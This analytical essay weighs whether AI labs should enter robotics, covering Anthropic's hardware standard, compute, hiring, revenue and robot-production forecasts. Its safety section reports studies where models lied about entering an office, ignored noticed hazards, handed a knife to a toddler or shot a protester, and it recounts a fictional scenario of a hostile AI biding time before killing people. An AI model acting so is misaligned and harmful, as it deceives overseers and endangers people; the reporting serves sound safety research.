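On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released a preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a specification for letting AI agents operate physical devices. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*, calls it the company's first foray into physical AI. It is Anthropic's first product in this area, but the company's robot-dog experiments began a year earlier.

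A modern laboratory may have a microscope, a machine that dispenses liquids and a robot arm from three manufacturers, each with its own software. Specialists can spend weeks or months making them work together. Anthropic says its standard cuts this to hours or minutes, in the following way:

1. Each machine gets a driver, a program that translates simple commands such as "read temperature" or "set temperature" into the machine's own instructions.
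2. The user adds facts that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, in ordinary language. The driver turns them into a reference file that lists what the machine can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.
3. The driver makes the machine visible on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it.
4. The agent reads the file and starts to send commands.
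5. If the work is too fast or too long for the agent to reason about every step, it writes a script that runs the commands without it.

The last step partly solves the speed problem of direct control. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how far the beam had moved, and tried again until it found the pattern. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. A general model can be slow to work out a job and still produce a fast machine, as long as the job, unlike clearing a dinner table, is much the same each time.

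The limits in the reference file can be quite simple. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of restricting a robot arm's speed and angles. If the robot dog in the 2025 experiment had had a limit of 0.3 metres a second, the mistaken command would have moved it

0.3 metres a second × 5 seconds = 1.5 metres

instead of five, and it would probably have stopped well short of the other team. Such a limit works even when the model or its user has made a mistake. But it applies equally whether an arm is holding a spoon or a scalpel, so it can't prevent every kind of harm.

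Partners have reported useful early results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon ran drug-dose experiments about three times as fast as before. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to its required frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. Anthropic chose which examples to publish, but it also describes a failure. When protein samples foamed at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook the resulting errors for software bugs until researchers corrected it. Anthropic says Claude still needs expert supervision because it learned about the physical world from text and images.

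This is an inexpensive way for Anthropic to move into physical work because other companies supply almost all the hardware. Customers already own the machines, and manufacturers such as Tecan, which makes liquid-handling equipment, are adding support for the standard themselves. Anthropic doesn't need a factory, and it doesn't need teleoperators to record movements because the machines can already move precisely. Most of them are single-purpose machines in controlled places, where today's robots do most of their work. The standard therefore lets Anthropic automate some physical work without waiting for general-purpose robots.

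The standard also works with other companies' models, and Anthropic plans to make it open source. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's science partnerships, told Forlini that the company doesn't want scientists to be locked in to one supplier. Anthropic can still profit from an open standard, because every machine an AI agent can operate is a possible new use for Claude.

### Safe answers and unsafe movements

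If companies are going to connect general models to machines, it matters whether a model that gives safe answers in a chat also behaves safely in a robot. In a December 2026 study from an Anthropic research fellowship, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations at home and at work. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the situations were described in text, but they did much worse when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

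The researchers warn that they designed the scenes to bring out failures, so these aren't real-world rates. For example, the Haiku result doesn't mean that a robot running the model would hand a knife to three in ten toddlers. The difference between the text and robot results is more informative than either rate.

The two failures probably need different remedies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often didn't understand their surroundings, and better vision should help with that. But it wouldn't have made Fable 5.1 honest about the office, because in those runs the model already knew or suspected where it had been.

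An independent study, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), found a similar gap when it gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger. The models took hazardous actions in 14% of cases in chat and 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for most of the increase, so the average overstates the problem for the leading closed models. In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard and then went ahead.

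*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve general models in 91 dangerous household scenes, such as one where the robot is told to close a microwave door with a cat in the way. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. But when the models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the hazard or the victim. Some accidents therefore happen because the model overlooks a danger, and others because it notices the danger and proceeds anyway.

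Specialised robot models aren't a safer alternative. The VLAs in that study almost never refused, and they did little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Once trained to do the tasks, they did more harm. A general model can at least refuse, though it often doesn't.

The evidence from real robots is more limited. In September 2026, Robocurve, which had tested GPT-6 Astra on robot arms the day after its release, published RoboHarm. In that study, Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a VLA called MolmoAct2 received five kinds of hazardous order. *Inspect Robots* (2026), which describes a shared tool for testing AI models in robots, reuses some of these orders, including "put the screwdriver into the toaster" and an order to stab a baby doll. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attempted such tasks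 without a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.

According to Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, the three models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials equally, each model received each order

300 ÷ (3 models × 5 orders) = 20 times,

so one model refused one order every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials. The total looks worse than it should for general models because one of the three was a VLA. A model may also reasonably treat a doll as a doll.

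Newer general models can do much better. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) had models control a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun it didn't need. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking its way in 21 of 30 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 never shot anyone. These results suggest that developers can train models to avoid at least the most obvious violence. The knife and microwave cases are harder because the instruction sounds harmless and the danger depends on who or what else is in the room.

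### Is safety a reason to stay out of robotics?

In its publications, Anthropic treats robots as something AI models will soon be able to use, and argues that developers should measure this ability early. It does not conclude from these results that a safety-minded lab should avoid robots. Berman and colleagues want better ways to give a model physical access with clear limits, so that it can move some objects but not others.

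Not building robots wouldn't keep Claude out of them. Robocurve put Fable 5.1 in control of real robot arms without Anthropic having to make any hardware. To stay out of robotics for safety reasons, Anthropic would have to stop its customers from connecting Claude to machines, but the Model Hardware Standard makes those connections easier.

The best objection to Anthropic's approach is that it helps people do what its own researchers have found to be risky. Anthropic can reply that developers already connect Claude to equipment with custom software, and a common driver gives them a place to set limits. It is also testing the standard with a small group first, and plans to build more safety tests during this period. It says it is developing a "physical safety roadmap" against misuse. How much this protects anyone depends on whether Anthropic would delay the open-source release if the tests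 went badly, because it can't withdraw the standard afterwards.

A robot maker has some safety tools that a model developer lacks. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues that protection shouldn't depend on the AI model being right, and proposes separate safety layers based on zones around people. A robot maker can build such a layer into the body, while Anthropic has to rely on manufacturers, or on users who enter sensible limits. King's College London researchers found that every model they tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm, and they want independent certification like that for aircraft. European rules are moving in this direction. The Next Web reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will start to cover AI-based safety functions on 20 January 2027.

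Safety also matters commercially. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home where humanoids make beds and hand out coffee, and argue that the scene will remain fiction without work on robot safety. A lab that made its models reliable in such places would have something valuable to sell to robot makers.

Leaving the hardware to others may have a legal advantage. The Oxford Martin article notes that courts haven't yet ruled on who is responsible when a robot follows a spoken command and hurts someone: the user, the manufacturer or the company that trained the model. By supplying only the model, Anthropic avoids being the manufacturer, though it could still be sued. Anthropic doesn't give this as a reason in its robot publications.

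The more likely explanation, though also an inference, is that building robots makes little business sense for Anthropic. The company already earns billions of dollars from Claude's work on computers, Claude's robot skills improved without special effort at least until June, and other companies are willing to supply the machines. Building a humanoid would be expensive and would gain Anthropic little that it couldn't get from a partner. The clearest sign that the company had changed its mind would be job ads for people to design motors and gears, like those OpenAI posted.

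## What does robotics take from language and agent work?

Besides paying for robots and salaries, a lab with a robotics programme gives up what the same chips, people and months could have achieved in language models or in agents, which are general models that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. Chips have so far been a surprisingly small part of this opportunity cost.

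### Does robotics need many chips?

The largest AI models for handling objects typically use about 1% as many arithmetic operations in training as frontier models in other fields, according to Epoch AI. Epoch collected 26 models that had moved physical objects with a real robot, fitted a trend to the largest of them and compared it with the trend for frontier models in August 2025.

Even 1% overstates how much of this computing goes to robotics. If part of a model affects the robot's movements, Epoch counts all the training that went into that part, so RT-2's total includes the vision-language model that Google built it from. The largest training run on robotics itself, for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, took about 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, which xAI released a month later, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the robot training used

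10²³ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 0.02%

as much. If Grok 4's training lasted 100 days, the same chips could have done the robot training in about half an hour.

Epoch's figures exclude Gemini Robotics, because Google DeepMind hasn't published enough to estimate its compute. They also exclude the compute used for simulations and for generating training data. Nvidia's Cosmos world models supplied data for the first GR00T model, and the largest of them took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as the GR00T model but less than 1% of Grok 4's total.

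Many of the best robot models come from labs that also train far larger general models. Epoch therefore thinks labs have enough chips for robotics but can't use more of them effectively, probably because they lack robot data and good hardware. More compute does help when labs have both. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024), an analysis of 327 papers, found that robot models improve with more data, larger models and more compute.

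By the same figures, OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand took 8.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, about half as much as GPT-2 in the same year. GPT-3 took 360 times as much as the hand. Closing the robotics team in 2020 can't have freed many chips by the standards of the next language model, so the people it freed were probably worth more to OpenAI than the chips.

Inside a lab, however, a robotics team can still struggle to get chips. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a minority of research computing spending at three AI companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest goes to experiments, so robotics researchers compete for chips with colleagues who want to test ideas for the next language model. Even a request for far less computing than Grok 4's training used can be turned down.

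Figure expects robotics to need far more chips. It has agreed with Nscale, a cloud computing company, to use up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips in Texas, starting in the second half of 2027. The initial commitment is $3.5 billion, and the companies intend to go above $6 billion. Figure says that data and computing are now its main limits, and that Index, its new dataset, grows by 35 minutes of recordings every second. If that rate held around the clock, Index would add 2,100 years of data a year and reach Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 48 years. At Generalist's 2025 pace, that would take 1,700 years.

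A company with that much data could plausibly use many more chips than robot developers did in 2025. But the deal covers at most 100,000 chips, and Figure won't have any of them before mid-2027. Nscale is also investing in Figure, so it may be paying for some of its own sales.

Other robot makers are increasing their spending from a much lower level. Unitree spent 127 million yuan (about $19 million) on research in the third quarter of 2026, three and a half times as much as a year earlier. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) reports that models and computing were the main reason for the increase, and that almost half the money from Unitree's stock-market listing will go to robot models.

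These are small sums for a frontier lab. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the same quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At that rate, it would spend as much as Figure's $3.5 billion in about a month and as much as Unitree's quarterly research budget in about four hours.

### Which people would a lab have to move?

The loss of researchers is more serious, because many people who work on robotics could work on language models instead. In 2025, OpenAI offered robotics research engineers a base salary of $295,000 to $530,000. A job site that carried that opening also listed an OpenAI research engineer role in applied AI at $250,000 to $555,000. The ranges are so similar that OpenAI was probably competing for many of the same people for both roles.

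Careers at Google DeepMind suggest the same. *「机器人黑手党」要来了，这群从 DeepMind 出走的人，正在搅动硅谷* (冯, 2026) follows 15 known members of its robotics team, ten of whom co-authored the RT-2 paper. One of the 15, Tianhe Yu, worked on both the RT robots and reinforcement learning for Gemini, then left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory in 2025. Sean Kirmani went to OpenAI, and Fei Xia joined Anthropic in 2026 after a short time at Meta.

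At least four of the 15 people started companies. Karol Hausman, Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong left to start Physical Intelligence with others in 2024, and Pete Florence started Generalist. Danny Driess later joined Physical Intelligence as an employee, and Coline Devin did the same at Generalist. The list is too short to show how fast DeepMind is losing people, since more than 200 worked on its July robot models, but it includes people who did much of the early work on VLAs.

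Robotics is also attracting people who worked on language models. O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, describes Louis Castricato, who was in his eighth year of studying language models at Brown University when he left to found Overworld, a world-model company. Castricato thinks the fundamental research on language models is finished and only applications remain. LeCun also left Meta to work on world models. A lab without a robotics programme may therefore lose some researchers it would like to keep, although starting one may train future competitors. Ashish Kumar, for example, a former AI lead for Tesla's Optimus, has co-founded a company that makes non-humanoid robots for skilled industrial work, according to The Information's *Former Tesla Optimus Lead is Launching an Industrial Robot Startup*.

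Hardware engineers come from a different hiring pool than language model researchers. In August, OpenAI (2026) offered $266,000 to $310,000 for a mechanical engineer to design touch and force sensors. OpenAI's *Firmware Engineer, Robotics* (2026) listed $185,000 to $268,000 for writing the low-level software that runs on the robot. Someone who designs force sensors wouldn't otherwise be training language models, so hiring them doesn't slow work on the next GPT.

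The same is true of most of the other staff a robot maker needs. OpenAI's September openings, which 小波 reviewed, included a field engineer to keep the data-collection stations running with almost no downtime, a workplace health and safety manager, and a lawyer for manufacturing contracts. Such hires cost money and take up senior managers' time, but a lab that hires 50 of them gives up less language-model research than one that moves ten of its best researchers to robots.

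### How much do agents and robots earn?

Coding agents quickly became a large business. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion, over double the figure at the start of January, according to Anthropic (2026).

Humanoid makers worldwide earned $540 million in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026). Most of that came from performances, research, teaching and data collection. Humanoids used for production work brought in only $78 million. At that pace they would earn $156 million a year, about a sixteenth of Claude Code's annualized revenue in February. Frost & Sullivan, the consultancy that compiled the figures, found that Tesla and Figure were still mostly building prototypes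 and using robots internally.

The humanoid total is uncertain. Frost & Sullivan ranks Ubtech first, with 620 million yuan in the half-year, but its rival AgiBot says it took in nearly 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Some of AgiBot's revenue may come from other products, or Frost & Sullivan may have missed a lot of sales. This uncertainty makes little difference to a lab's decision, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), or about $540 million every three days.

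The market for industrial robots, at about $40 billion, is much larger than the market for humanoids, but machines for carmakers and electronics factories dominate it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) aren't sure that more capable robots would add much there, because narrow machines already do most of the factory work that suits them. They see a bigger opportunity in homes. They think many people would buy a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability, even at about $20,000.

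Robots can also be profitable. Unitree made a net profit of 113 million yuan on third-quarter revenue of 665 million yuan, a 17% margin. But it makes that money by selling hardware, a business OpenAI and Anthropic would have to learn.

### Why hardware takes longer

Faster programming doesn't help much when engineers have to wait for a machine shop. Suppose they need two weeks to redesign a gearbox and six weeks to have it made, fitted and tested. They can try about six versions a year. If AI reduced the design time to nothing, they could try eight or nine. A software team that runs one test every working night can try about 250 ideas a year.

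Programming has become much faster. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September and that each engineer produced over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic's robot-dog experiment showed. But even a small part of that gain would make a year spent waiting for parts seem a greater loss.

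Safety work adds to the delay. OpenAI's job listing *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* describes someone who will identify the ways a robot could hurt people, set requirements to prevent those injuries, and collect evidence for future certification. The engineer has to start at the beginning of the project because a heavy arm or an exposed joint is hard to change later. If a robot's wrist breaks in a thousand homes, somebody has to visit or collect every robot, whereas a developer can correct an agent's spreadsheet mistakes for all customers at once by changing the model.

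Once a company has a working prototype, it has to redesign the robot for mass production, then organise suppliers, quality checks and repairs. AgiBot told Global Times that these are "entirely separate challenges". It had built 20,000 humanoids by September, so it has more experience with these challenges than any frontier lab.

Each new customer can also take time. Rivière and Denain consider transfer, a robot's ability to cope with new objects and places, the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. They worry less about slow movement. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day, enough to do what a person does in two to almost seven hours.

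### Dividing a billion dollars

The delay matters because a lab can reinvest what it earns from agents while it waits for robots. Suppose it has $1 billion to divide between them and compares the results after six years. Money spent on agents earns 50% a year, and the lab puts the proceeds back into agents. Money spent on robots earns nothing until the sixth year, when it comes back fourfold. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works:

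Agents: $1 billion × 1.5⁶ ≈ $11.4 billion

Robots: $1 billion × 4 = $4 billion

Agents return far more, although the robots quadrupled the lab's money. But if competitors catch up after a year and prices fall, so that agents earn 50% in the first year and only 10% in each of the next five, the same billion grows to $2.4 billion (1.5 × 1.1⁵ ≈ 2.4), which is less than the robots return.

| Share spent on robots | Result if agents keep earning 50% | Result if agents earn 50% once, then 10% |
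|---|---|---|
| None | $11.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 20% | $9.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 50% | $7.7 billion | $3.2 billion |
| All | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |

Robots become the better investment when the average return on agents falls below about 26% a year, because 1.26⁶ ≈ 4. If robots paid off after three years instead of six, they would beat agents even at 50% a year, by $4 billion to $3.4 billion. But with only a 60% chance of success, robots would return $2.4 billion on average, no better than agents in the right-hand column.

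In this example the best choice is always all or nothing, because the last dollar earns as much as the first. In practice, the first few million dollars spent on robots can be unusually valuable. Anthropic's small experiments showed how quickly Claude was improving at robotics, and they didn't require a factory.

Labs seem to expect something closer to the middle column. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% in the three months to September, which Mowshowitz calls a slowdown. Revenue growth isn't the same as a return on investment, and much of the revenue is spent on computing. Still, a company that grows this fast has little reason to wait six years for a fourfold return.

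Lack of money doesn't explain Anthropic's choice. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in October. Its computing commitments, about $800 billion, will take up most of that cash, but a programme on the scale of Figure's $6 billion plan would add less than 1% to them. Good researchers and managers' attention are harder to get than money.

### Building, partnering or waiting

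A lab that builds its own robot decides what data the robot records. 小波 explains that the joints determine which movements the robot can make, the sensors determine what it can detect, and the controller determines how much a failed attempt reveals. If a policy keeps failing because a finger has too much play, a lab with its own hardware team can change the finger, while a lab that rents its robots has to train the model to work around the fault.

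A partnership saves the lab most of the expense and delay of hardware, but the partner may keep the recordings. After Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI, OpenAI had to collect its own data.

Investing takes a lab even less effort. Alphabet's investment arm CapitalG has invested in Physical Intelligence, so Google's parent company can still profit from a business that its former researchers founded. But owning shares doesn't normally give an investor a right to the robot's recordings or a say in its design. DeepSeek got a little more from Unitree by signing a development agreement alongside its investment.

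Waiting makes most sense if better general models will make today's methods obsolete. Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argued in August, three weeks before GPT-6 Astra's release, that this could happen in several ways. A general model might control robots or direct smaller policies. It might build simulations accurate enough to replace real practice, turn ordinary video into usable robot data, or invent a better way to train robots. In any of these cases, a lab that had spent years on teleoperation would no longer need many of its recordings.

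Astra has since shown that the first of these is possible, at least for simple tasks. But the essay also gives reasons for doubt. Robots may need physical data that no general model can infer, and coding agents had not yet greatly accelerated robotics despite their success elsewhere. Specialised models might also become good enough to win the customers before general models catch up.

How much a lab loses by waiting depends on how quickly it could catch up. It could catch up in compute almost at once. Epoch points out that if data and hardware improve, developers could move to much larger training runs very quickly, because the chips already exist. A lab that normally trains with 100 times as much compute as a robot company would be very well placed to do this.

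Data and hardware take much longer. OpenAI's laboratory needed about a year to reach 100 data collectors, and Tesla is still setting up its supply chain five years after it announced Optimus. A lab that starts late could buy a company that has both, but the price may rise while it waits. According to 冯, Physical Intelligence's valuation rose from $5.6 billion to nearly $20 billion within a year.

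A lab that wants to wait before entering robotics can protect itself by negotiating for what it couldn't quickly build. The right to train on a partner's recordings, including those of failures, would be more useful than a small shareholding. A say in which sensors the partner installs would also be more useful, because the lab can't add touch measurements to video after it is recorded.

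## Should a lab automate AI research first and leave robots for later?

A lab that waits for better general models could also try to get them sooner, by having AI do the work of AI researchers. The argument for doing this before robotics has three steps:

1. AI can automate AI research, because researchers do nearly all of it on computers.
2. Automated researchers would then solve robot control much faster than people can now.
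3. Most of today's robotics work will therefore soon be out of date, so a lab should put its chips and people into research automation first.

### Who believes this?

Among the heads of frontier labs, Dario Amodei comes closest to arguing that a lab should automate AI research first and leave robots for later. In February 2026 Patel asked him whether robotics would be solved quickly once AI could match a data centre full of geniuses. Amodei answered that models could learn to control robots in several ways, such as training on video games, simulated robots or computer screens. He also expects models to become much better than people at designing robots. He said robotics would eventually earn trillions of dollars but would take a little longer to change than other work: "maybe tack on another year or two". He didn't say that labs should stay out of robotics in the meantime.

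Sam Altman expects research and robots to speed each other up. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he suggested that people might make the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way". Those robots could then run the mines, lorries and factories that produce more robots, which could build chip factories and data centres. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Altman said in July 2026 that AGI was very close and that robots would have their ChatGPT moment within two to three years. OpenAI is already designing a humanoid, so he evidently doesn't want to leave the hardware until later.

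In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research first, and robots matter only after it has built superintelligent AI. The US government then uses that AI to industrialise quickly and make robots in large numbers. In the version that ends in disaster, the AI is secretly hostile and kills people with a bioweapon once the robots are in place. It presumably waits because it needs people to keep the power stations and chip factories running until then. The scenario is fiction, not evidence about how fast robots can multiply, but it shows why the order matters for safety as well as for profit.

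### Could automated researchers solve robot control?

Research automation is already well under way, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But Amodei told Patel that some parts of AI research were not speeding up as fast as coding. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a test for whether progress would sustain itself. Suppose a lab doubles its research effort without buying more chips. If its algorithms become at least twice as good, the lab can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, and they can repeat the process. Past research suggests a good chance that the algorithms would improve this much, though the returns could also be too low.

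In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control robots. He reasons that it would already have the necessary skills, because mechanical engineers and animators need spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and Binder infers that machines have long been good enough for skilled work and have lacked only a competent controller.

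The history supports him more on hardware than on control. A human operator has a lifetime of practice handling objects, while GPT-6 Astra reasons well about where things should go but still fails at much of the work that depends on force.

Automated researchers would also have to wait for physical trials. If one attempt at a task takes a minute, 10,000 attempts take one robot a week, however fast the researchers think. With 100 robots, they take less than two hours. Simulation can replace many of these trials, but it is least reliable for delicate contact, where the models most need practice. A lab that wants its automated researchers to solve robot control quickly should therefore have a fleet of test robots ready for them.

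### How fast can factories make robots?

Good control software would still need robots to run on. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they don't expect that pace to last, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

A new robot factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine if cost doesn't matter. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. American companies can save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

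The factories also need parts. Cameras and batteries are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, are not. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

even if nobody else buys any. Estimates for such parts are rough. Denain and Rivière put world output of harmonic reducers, another type, at 12 million a year, about five times the figure implied by reports from Tesla's shareholder meeting.

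A surge in demand would increase robot production, but not immediately. During the Second World War, American synthetic rubber production took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite enormous government spending. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In their scenario, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible.

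Other forecasters disagree widely. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that going from a working prototype to 100 million robots would take 10 to 20 years. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, replies that robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. An AI that could operate today's robots well would already have some to use, and factories would be making more.

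Denain and Rivière's figures imply that converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoid robots a year. They expect a humanoid factory to produce about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while a car factory produces about 0.1 cars, and the world's car factories make roughly 90 million vehicles a year. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, estimating in *Once robots can do physical jobs* that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. This is hard to believe, because the factories would have to produce about 12 times as many robots per square foot as Denain and Rivière expect.

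| Forecaster | What happens first | Robots expected |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | Someone builds a working prototype | 100 million or more after 10–20 years |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots become very useful at the end of 2027; people run the factories | 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030; 5–10 million is plausible |
| Binder | AGI arrives | Tens of millions within a few years |
| Todd | Companies convert car factories | Perhaps 1 billion a year in under five years |

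Denain and Rivière's forecast is the most useful for a lab because they count factories and parts. It may be too low if research is automated, since they assume that ordinary engineers are in charge and that robots don't yet help build robots.

### What if robots build robots?

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is about what happens when they do. Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages:

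1. AI directs human workers. It might make each worker about twice as productive and each company about three times as productive, or six times in all. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that production could speed up by the full six times, because new factories take time to build.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Machines make products with atomic precision, which is a form of nanotechnology.

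To gauge the speed of the second stage, they estimate that the world's machines and factories could produce new goods equal to their own value in about a year, given present technology and plenty of AI to manage the work. The number of robots could therefore double annually, though they expect the first doublings to take a few years in practice.

Doublings then get faster, because manufacturers learn as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar's middle assumption is that the doubling time falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in production. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, and 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 10¹⁴. That is a billionfold increase, enough for three tenfold cuts:

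1 year ÷ 10³ ≈ 9 hours

On their conservative assumption, the doubling time falls to a few days instead. A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings. If the first took a year and each one was 21% shorter than the last, as the middle assumption implies, all 30 would take less than five years. That is so extreme that something left out of the calculation would probably slow growth first. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge one possible reason, which is that factories or power lines may not get cheaper as quickly as robots do.

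Binder reached a similar starting speed by a different method, using US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. This supports the one-year estimate, but both calculations assume that robots can already do all the work.

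One objection is that people would want to consume much of the output rather than reinvest it. If they kept consuming about 80% of it, as they do today, Davidson and Hadshar's doublings would take five times as long. But Binder finds that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, and he expects competition to push countries to reinvest more. He argues in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that growth would be fast even under heavy regulation.

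Raw materials are another possible limit. Binder replies that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth. This covers the cost of minerals but not the delay in getting them. A new mine can take more than a decade to go from exploration to production, and robot factories can't use its copper until then.

Some readers of Davidson and Hadshar's forecast made the opposite complaint, that it underrates superintelligence. The forecast assumes AI will match the best people but not surpass them. One reader estimated that it implies growth two to four times slower than in *AI 2027*.

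For a lab deciding when to start on robotics, the early years of growth matter more than how fast growth eventually becomes. Even Binder expects total production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and again in two more. Building the first robots, machine tools and power stations is the slow part, and people have to do most of that work.

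### Can robots build data centres?

In October 2026, Altman said OpenAI would point its robotics programme at data centres. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres*, reports that he called self-replicating data centres "within grasp" in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The idea is a loop:

1. A better model controls robots more skilfully.
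2. The robots run chip factories, make turbines and solar panels, and build data centres.
3. The extra computing power helps the lab train a better model and run more copies of it.

If the loop worked, robotics would speed up AI research instead of competing with it for chips. That would undermine the case for leaving robots until later.

But people still do nearly all of the work in the second step. They have to make the first robots, raise the money, find the land, get permits, connect the site to the grid, install the chipmaking machines and repair the robots. Collison asked whether permits and parts, rather than labour, were delaying data centres. Altman's answer was that robots could make more of the parts, which would solve the shortage "over a long period of time", but this doesn't help with permits.

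Explaining the memory shortage, Altman told Collison that memory makers are cautious about building factories even when prices are high, because they remember nearly going bankrupt after building too many. Robots could make a memory factory cheaper, but its owner would still have to bet that customers will want the chips.

Making the first million humanoids will also take time. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, production reaches about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If it then grows steadily to between 1.5 and 3 million a year by the end of 2030, manufacturers would make the millionth in late 2029, and would have sold most of them to customers with other uses. A loop run by humanoids is therefore unlikely to supply much computing power before the 2030s, though fixed arms and other specialised machines could help sooner.

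### When does an early start pay?

Suppose AI automates research in year *T*, and automated researchers need another *c* years to solve robot control. A robot factory takes *L* years to build and supply with parts. A lab that waits until *T* to start the factory has useful robots at

*T* + the larger of *c* and *L*

while a lab that starts early enough has them at *T* + *c*. Waiting costs *L* − *c* years if the factory takes longer than the software, and nothing if it doesn't.

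If *T* is the start of 2029 and *c* is one year, the low end of Amodei's "year or two", the software will be ready at the start of 2030.

| Factory and suppliers | *L* | Latest start that causes no delay | Delay if the lab waits until 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast new factory in China | 9 months | April 2029 | None |
| New factory in the West, parts available | 2 years | January 2028 | 1 year |
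| New factory in the West, some new suppliers | 3 years | January 2027 | 2 years |
| Largely new supply chain, as Tesla is building | 5 years | January 2025 | 4 years |

Whether the saved years are worth paying for depends on how sure the lab is about *T*. Suppose the three-year factory would earn $300 million a year once robots were useful, and would cost $200 million a year in interest, upkeep and ageing equipment while it stood idle. Starting in 2027 saves two years, worth $600 million. Each year that *T* slips past 2029 adds an idle year, so the gain in millions of dollars is

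600 − 200 × (*T* − 2029)

which reaches zero at *T* = 2032. With these invented numbers, a lab should start the factory in 2027 if it expects automated research before 2032, and wait if it expects it later. So a lab that is confident AI will soon do its research has more reason to start on factories now, not less, provided it wants robots at all.

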